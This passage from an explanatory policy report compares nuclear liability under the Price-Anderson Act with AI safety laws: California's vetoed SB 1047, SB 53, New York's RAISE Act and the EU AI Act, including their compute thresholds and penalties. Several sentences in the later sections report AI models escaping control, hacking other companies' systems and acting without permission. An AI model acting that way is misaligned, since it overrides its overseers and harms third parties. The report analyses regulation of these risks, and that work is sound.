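The agency would also have to decide how much danger to accept. George Larrick, who ran the FDA when the 1962 amendments passed, said that the FDA would have had to take insulin off the market if it had used a dictionary definition of "safety". Insulin is dangerous, but the FDA allowed it because it keeps people with diabetes alive. An agency judging a general-purpose model would have to weigh the model's dangers against the benefits of all its uses, including ones nobody had discovered yet. The FDA can approve a drug for one disease and refuse it for another, but blocking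 a model's release would delay every use at once. A mistaken refusal could therefore do far more harm than keeping one heart drug off the market.

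## Nuclear power: liability capped before the first accident

Congress decided who would pay for a nuclear accident before private companies had caused one, whereas it regulated steamboats and medicines mostly after disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what companies would owe, because they refused to build reactors without a limit. Congress later made every operator of a large reactor help pay for an accident at any such reactor. Critics call the scheme a subsidy, while supporters say it pays victims more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would.

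### Why companies would not build reactors

Nuclear power was a government monopoly until 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors. That year Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress that an accident could cost more than the total assets of any contractor or insurer. A history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors, covers the negotiations that followed.

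Ten insurance executives studied the government's reactor records in 1955. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. Insurers had never offered more than $15 million of cover to any other industry. They formed three pools that together offered $60–65 million for each nuclear installation, but the nuclear companies wanted more. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, had at first planned to go ahead anyway, but in March 1956 its president said it would build its reactor and not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not start building.

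Companies were cautious because their managers feared ruin, even though the judgment-proof problem should have made them too bold. The decision rule includes only average losses. General Electric made many other products, and by building a few reactors for uncertain profits it would have risked losing the whole business in a single accident. Philip Sporn, president of American Gas and Electric, also pointed out that only experience with reactors would show how dangerous they were, but nobody could get that experience without insurance.

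Some members of Congress were skeptical. Representative Chet Holifield said that companies which had campaigned for a private nuclear industry were "suddenly becoming a little coy". The companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and nobody tested their threat because Congress limited their liability before their reactors were ready. Consolidated Edison's original plan suggests that a few large companies might have gone ahead without a limit.

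### What the 1957 Act gave them

Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator bought $60 million of private insurance and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. Nobody owed anything beyond that $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report prepared for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, puts the total at about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. The $500 million figure had no technical basis. James Ramey, a congressional staff director, suggested it because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

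Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, had drafted a bill with no limit on the government's payments, so that victims would be fully compensated. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check". Congress could have relieved the companies of liability and still promised to pay victims in full, but it chose a cap that protected the federal budget as well as the companies.

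Amendments made the scheme more generous to victims. Since 1966, people harmed by a severe release of radiation have had to prove only their injury, its cost and its cause, which is close to strict liability. They also don't need to work out which company was at fault, because the operator's insurance covers its builders and suppliers too.

The most important change came in 1975, when Congress required the owner of each large reactor to pay up to $5 million after a serious accident at any such reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, the owners' promised payments reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they covered the full $560 million limit, so the government no longer had to guarantee any of it for large reactors.

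### Who would pay today

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe the present layers:

- **Private insurance:** Each site carries $500 million of cover, which all its reactors share. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers provides it, and the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
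- **Pooled payments:** If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay equal amounts for each reactor, up to about $158 million. This would raise about $15 billion. They pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.
- **Surcharge:** If that is still not enough, owners can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

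Operators owe nothing above that amount. Congress has committed to considering further compensation, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

The table shows how the layers would divide the cost of three accidents, each involving one reactor. The largest loss, $56.8 billion, is the highest figure that Arceneaux and colleagues found in operators' own studies of their most extreme accidents. The lowest figure in those studies was about $6 billion.

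| Harm to the public | Insurers pay | Operators pay | Share per reactor | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| $56.8 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $40.5 billion |

After the $10 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay $100 million, or 1% of the harm, the same amount as the owner of any other reactor. Collecting the money would take about four years. After the largest accident, collection would take about seven years, and the public would still bear most of the loss.

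Small reactors do not belong to the pool. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each could carry a single insurance policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay for harm above that, up to a total of $560 million. Such a plant would produce nearly half as much power as a typical large reactor but would not have to help pay for an accident at another plant.

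### A subsidy or a guarantee?

Critics argue that the cap spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. They point to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which released radiation from three reactors. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the harm to the public at more than $90 billion. Operators' liability for a similar American accident would stop at $47.8 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put Fukushima's total damages at more than $200 billion.

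The figures above allow a rough estimate of the subsidy. Suppose that one meltdown in ten causes the $56.8 billion loss and that the rest stay below the cap. The result then depends on how often reactors melt down. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that a government-commissioned study put the chance at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, while the premiums that insurers were charging around 1981 implied about 1 in 400. The subsidy is

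$40.5 billion × 1/10 × the yearly chance of a meltdown,

which comes to about $200,000 a year per reactor on the official figure and $10 million on the insurers'. A large reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, so even the higher estimate is only about $1.30 per megawatt-hour, a few percent of a typical wholesale price. But if the worst accident cost $200 billion, the higher estimate would rise to about $46 million a year, or nearly $6 per megawatt-hour. The subsidy is therefore small unless very large accidents are fairly likely, and there is little experience from which to judge that.

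People living near two planned plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court. A federal district judge agreed that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses and encouraged carelessness. In a legal version of the externality argument, the judge also objected that victims would bear the cost of an industry that benefited everyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in June 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* Chief Justice Burger wrote that any figure would be arbitrary when nobody could measure the risk. He answered the objection that the cap would encourage carelessness by saying that it did not weaken the government's safety reviews, and that the operator itself would probably suffer the largest loss and might go bankrupt. The Court also thought a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for the right to sue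 a company that might soon run out of money.

Without the pooled fund, victims of a $10 billion accident would have to collect from one utility, which might not have $10 billion. The pool reduces this judgment-proof problem by making the whole industry's money available, but that does not explain why operators' payments should stop at $16.3 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year in pooled payments before some got into financial trouble. If the present annual payments continued for 20 years, they would raise about $47 billion. Congress could therefore raise the cap substantially without increasing operators' annual payments, although victims would wait longer for the money.

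### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, nine months after the Supreme Court's decision, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the building around the reactor contained most of the radioactive material. Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public.

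When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, insurers had $140 million of cover available, according to the NRC. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including $29 million in legal and other expenses. Private insurance covered the full amount, so other reactor operators paid nothing, and no American accident has yet required their pooled payments.

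The cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public. This supports Burger's claim that the operator would suffer most, at least when the reactor building contains the radiation. At Fukushima, where it did not, the public's losses were enormous. The NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay for a cleanup, so it began to require property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site. This protects the public from an abandoned reactor, but it also covers some of the loss that Burger expected to discourage owners from being careless.

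### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A presidential commission blamed the Three Mile Island accident largely on poor training and on the industry's failure to pass on lessons from earlier faults. Utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect plants, rate them and circulate the best practices they find.

Pooled liability probably had little to do with the decision to create INPO, because an owner then risked only $5 million per reactor. Utilities had more to fear from another accident that turned the public against nuclear power or led the government to close plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The maximum pooled payment has since grown to $166 million per reactor, so operators now also have a larger financial stake in each other's safety.

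INPO's power comes partly from insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) explains that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join INPO. The insurer is also the only company that currently sells the property insurance the NRC requires, so an operator that left INPO could find it hard to keep its reactors running. In one case INPO told a utility's board and the NRC about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

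American reactors seem to have become much safer. Before the accident, the country's commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years (the operating years of all reactors added together). They have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. If the chance of a meltdown had stayed at 1 in 400 per reactor per year, there would have been about ten.

The effect of peer inspection is much harder to isolate, because the NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning over the same period, and operators gained experience. Trout cites researchers who judged INPO very effective, but they studied how it worked and had no comparable group of plants without it. Trout also lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons for INPO's success, so it might have done less without a strong regulator.

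The evidence on insurance is weaker still. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and can charge more where it finds problems. Its ratings tend to agree with those of the NRC and INPO, which suggests that insurers can recognize a badly run plant but does not show that the surcharges improve one. A surcharge on a $1.1 million premium is also small for a reactor that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Insurers seem to have judged the overall risk well. Trout cites a 1992 study that compared the two estimates of meltdown risk with the accident record and found the insurers' figure more accurate. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has proposed a similar scheme for AI developers.

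### Did stricter rules lead to dirtier electricity?

After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to plants already running and to those under construction. Critics of the agency argue that builders had to redo finished work and wait longer for approval, which made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead.

Delay is costly because a utility pays interest for years before it can sell any electricity. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labor and materials, spread evenly over the construction period, and the utility borrows at 10%. With interest, the plant costs about $1.3 billion if construction takes six years and $1.8 billion if it takes twelve.

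Coal smoke kills people even when a power station works as designed. Estimates for European coal plants in the 2000s put deaths at around 25 per million megawatt-hours. At that rate, a coal plant that produced as much electricity as one large reactor would kill about 200 people a year. Modern filters reduce the number, but a rule that led a utility to choose coal over nuclear power could easily kill more people than it saved. Nuclear regulators have much the same bias as drug regulators, since the public would blame them for a meltdown but not for deaths from coal smoke.

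The main problem with this argument is that orders for new reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities eventually canceled every American reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and then grew less than half as fast, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind. Rules adopted after the accident cannot explain the collapse, but earlier ones may have contributed, because regulation was already becoming stricter in the early 1970s.

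Interest costs also make it hard to separate the causes. In the example, six extra years cost the same $500 million whether the NRC changed a rule, the contractor made mistakes, or the utility slowed the work because it no longer needed the power. High interest rates around 1980 made all of these delays more expensive.

More recent projects suggest that construction and fuel prices matter a great deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes how Congress tried in 2005 to revive the industry with tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays. By late 2008 companies had announced up to 30 new reactors. Natural gas then became cheaper, future limits on carbon dioxide became uncertain, and most of the projects stopped, even though the insurance against regulatory delays was still available. Two pairs of identical reactors, one in Georgia and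 one in South Carolina, went ahead but ran far over budget. The Georgia reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, but the owners of the South Carolina pair abandoned the project in 2017.

Thirteen older American reactors closed between 2013 and April 2022. Seven could not compete in their local electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three closed under agreements with state regulators. Safety rules may have contributed by raising running costs, but cheap gas and renewable energy were the main competition. Congress still considers licensing too slow, and in 2024 it told the NRC to make the process more efficient. The agency has since issued new regulations for advanced reactors, partly in response to orders from President Trump.

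Even if safety rules pushed utilities towards coal, the rules were only part of the reason. Coal plants paid for little of the harm their smoke caused, so coal looked cheaper than it was. A corrective tax on the smoke would have reduced that advantage without making reactors less safe.

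## California and New York: from a vetoed bill to disclosure laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given AI developers a new duty to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that failed, whereas Congress had prepared for nuclear accidents by limiting what companies would owe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California and New York later adopted laws that mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Both laws apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, so they don't cover some of the most capable models of 2026.

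### What SB 1047 would have required

A compute threshold limits a rule to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and covered a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Such thresholds are convenient because a developer can work out before training whether the rules will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

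The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

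The main provisions were:

- Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and write a safety plan that explained how it would test for dangers. It had to publish the plan but could remove trade secrets.
- Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
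- From 2026, an independent auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year.
- The developer had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If a model did something that no user had asked for, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, that was an incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could report dangers to the state, and the developer could not punish them for it.
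- The Attorney General could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

The bill centered on a duty of care. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider, among other things, how the quality of its safety plan compared with that of similar developers' plans. This comparison would be a weak test if competition led every developer to do too little, although the bill did not make it decisive.

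The bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift liability onto their customers. If a developer had deliberately arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability, a court could have made its affiliated companies pay, so a rich company could not have protected itself by putting a dangerous model in a poor subsidiary. This would have protected W in the decision rule, but it could not have raised W above what the whole group of companies owned.

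### Supporters, opponents and amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said society had a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands". Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety among its supporters. In late August 2024 the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill's full name.

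Technology companies and trade associations opposed the bill. The startup investor Y Combinator wrote an open letter against an early version, and more than 140 AI startups signed it. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, legislators under pressure from the industry removed a clause that would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. They also changed the oversight plan, settling on a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

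The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI instead of those who develop it. But someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon almost certainly couldn't pay the damages and probably doesn't fear a lawsuit. The developer has money to lose and can add safeguards that affect every user, so making it liable is likely to prevent more harm. Punishing misuse also wouldn't prevent a model from causing damage on its own.

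The bill was unlikely to ruin small companies with compliance costs, another fear of its critics, because it applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on further training of a model the bill already covered.

Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had a stronger complaint. The bill exempted copies that other people controlled from its shutdown requirement, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so the bill would have discouraged companies from publishing their most powerful models. That might prevent a disaster, but it would also deprive the public of free tools whose benefits the developer never captures.

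The double threshold was a flaw. The student note cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, that the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At the lower price, a developer could use more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, so the bill would have missed larger and larger models as computing became cheaper.

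### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

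Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. But that was a reason to extend the bill to smaller models, and the veto left large models without rules as well. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that small, specialized models cannot be regulated. That may be true of a model a few people train in secret, but a large company's cheaper models are easy enough to find.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This objection is weaker for catastrophic risks than for hiring bias, where the danger depends on the use, because a model that answers simple questions for one customer may help another attack a power grid. Most of the bill's duties applied to the developer once per model or once a year, and a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions had no duties.

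Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a point-by-point reply, described the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates the bill, which would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. That description better fits the law that Newsom signed a year later. Senator Wiener's office warned that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable and that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

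Newsom wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Such evidence is scarce before an accident, and developers hold most of it. He appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative, and they published their report in June 2025.

### What California passed in 2025

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a response to the dilemma that early rules may turn out to be bad, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose information that could guide later laws.

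SB 53 keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the $100 million condition (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that evades control.

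A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The law specifies which topics the framework must cover but leaves the standards to the developer. For example, the framework must describe how the developer uses outside experts to test its models, but the developer can decide how much testing they do. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

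Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An older law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but few dangerous practices violate SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who warns of a dangerous but legal practice may therefore have less protection.

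Legislators repeatedly weakened SB 53 before passing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) connects this to lobbying by the technology industry. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the changes included removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, removing protection for contractors who report dangers, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it even though the committee called it "very light-touch".

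### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the original would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law.

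New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so being based in California does not exempt a company. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California. New York gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules.

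| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
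| Penalty cap | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

### How much of the risk the laws internalise

SB 53's penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that maximum equals about ten minutes of sales, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about half an hour.

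The penalty is also tiny compared with the risk. In the worked example based on Anthropic, releasing the model created about $71 billion of expected harm that the company could not pay for. A $1 million fine, even if certain, would be about 1/71,000 of that amount.

SB 53 also fines developers for breaking their promises or failing to report, not for causing harm. A developer that followed a weak framework would owe no fine under SB 53 even after a catastrophe, although victims could still sue under ordinary liability law. Tying fines to promises gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

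SB 1047's penalties would have been larger. If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, its developer could have been fined $100 million for a first violation. That is still small beside $71 billion, so the bill's provisions for stopping dangerous releases and recovering damages would have mattered more than its penalties.

Disclosure may still make developers more careful. A court could use a published framework as evidence of what a careful developer does. Developers can also see what their rivals have promised, and the race models suggest that agreements to slow down last longer when each side can monitor the other. Regulators learn about dangers that only developers knew about, which weakens one of Shavell's arguments for leaving precautions to the companies.

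The effect of these disclosure laws depends on whether the disclosures are true. The Attorney General can sue a developer for a misleading statement, but without independent audits the state relies mainly on whistleblowers and what companies report. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate AI systems and more complete information about serious incidents.

### Models below the threshold

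On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier.

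Neither law covers these models. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other major changes. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures already include the later stages, so counting them does not bring the models over the threshold. New York uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so the result should be the same there.

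Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, because a company qualifies as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the law's threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may be above the threshold, while several of its Opus models are probably below. Anthropic does not have to publish risk assessments or report incidents for models below the threshold, though the law encourages it to report incidents. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who warn about any general-purpose model their company develops.

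The gap in SB 53 appeared at one of the largest developers because the company had learned to train very capable models with less computing. In the bill's preamble, the legislature had instead warned that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In September, Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that SB 53 had not applied to a hack by OpenAI's AI and that Wiener called this a mistake.

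A lower threshold would not by itself bring all such incidents under the law. When an escaped model breaks into another company's computers, the law treats it as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined some incidents more broadly, but legislators narrowed those definitions to events that had already caused harm. SB 1047 would have required reports of dangerous near misses, but only for models above its own thresholds.

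Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible. But developers usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders cannot check how efficient Anthropic's competitors are, and regulators have to trust each company's own count.

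Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two years of progress. After that, equally capable models would again fall below the threshold. McCandlish argues that rules should also depend on what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

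Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as a possible measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it, along with other measurements, to set limits on development. Pretraining loss would show when a company had trained a better model with the same computing power, but it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

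The clause that legislators removed from SB 1047 would have dealt with the problem more directly, because it covered models that performed as well as those above the threshold. It would also have been harder to apply, since a developer would have needed to predict a model's abilities before training it. A simpler rule would cover every general-purpose model from a company with more than $500 million in revenue. That would include Anthropic's efficient models, but not a dangerous model from a small company. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed that coverage in September 2025.

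### Reports so far and the next steps

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The number of incident reports is also unknown, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized summaries of these reports starting January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

California has started to move back towards stricter rules. In September 2026, amid alarm about AI systems acting without permission, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

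California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change SB 53's definition of a frontier model. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. They will therefore have to pass another bill to cover the models the law now leaves out.

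## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act probably covers many of the models that fall outside the laws of California and New York, because its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before AI had caused any catastrophe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer billions of dollars or take a model off the European market. But the Act mainly regulates products on sale, and its first serious test concerns models that developers were still testing.

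### How the Act came to cover general-purpose models

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it meant to regulate particular uses of AI. The draft banned a few uses and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fitted none of these categories. Lawmakers decided to cover the models themselves after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

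The strongest opposition came near the end of the negotiations, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies then training large models, also lobbied against strict rules. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise reached that December applied the heaviest ones only to the most powerful models.

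Most frontier developers are American, so most EU countries could expect safer models at little cost to their own companies. France and Germany had more to lose, because they hoped to have frontier developers of their own. ChatGPT also drew attention to general-purpose AI without a disaster. Lawmakers already had a bill they could amend, just as Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill when thalidomide became news in 1962.

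### What developers must do

Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it works and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk, specific to the most advanced models, of a large effect on the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Unlike California's law, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Commission counts weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among these risks.

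The European Commission's *Article 51*, its online edition of that part of the Act, explains that a model presumably belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four duties for developers of such models:

- **Evaluation:** They must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
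- **Risk mitigation:** They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- **Incident reporting:** They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay".
- **Security:** They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to belong in the class, but the Commission decides. Publishing a model for anyone to download does not exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk.

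The Commission can also change the threshold or add a model below it to the class, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another bill. The Act can therefore adapt more easily if companies learn to train capable models with less computing. But developers don't have to notify the Commission about a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission might not learn how capable the model is until after its release.

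The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, which Yoshua Bengio and other experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, gives more detail. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign it must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not.

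OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists some of the commitments, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Developers still have considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable, but it is harder for them to use a weak safety plan than in California because the Commission can reject a plan that falls short of the Act.

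### Powers and fines

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if the discussions fail.

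The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, so it could be fined up to about $12 billion. That is about 11 days of Alphabet's revenue and about 12,000 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

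The fine could change a developer's decision if complying costs less than the expected penalty. Suppose the Act requires three more months of testing, which would cost the company in the earlier example about $1 billion if no customers left. If its annual revenue is $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. A company that cares only about money would then do the testing only if it put the chance of the maximum fine above two-thirds.

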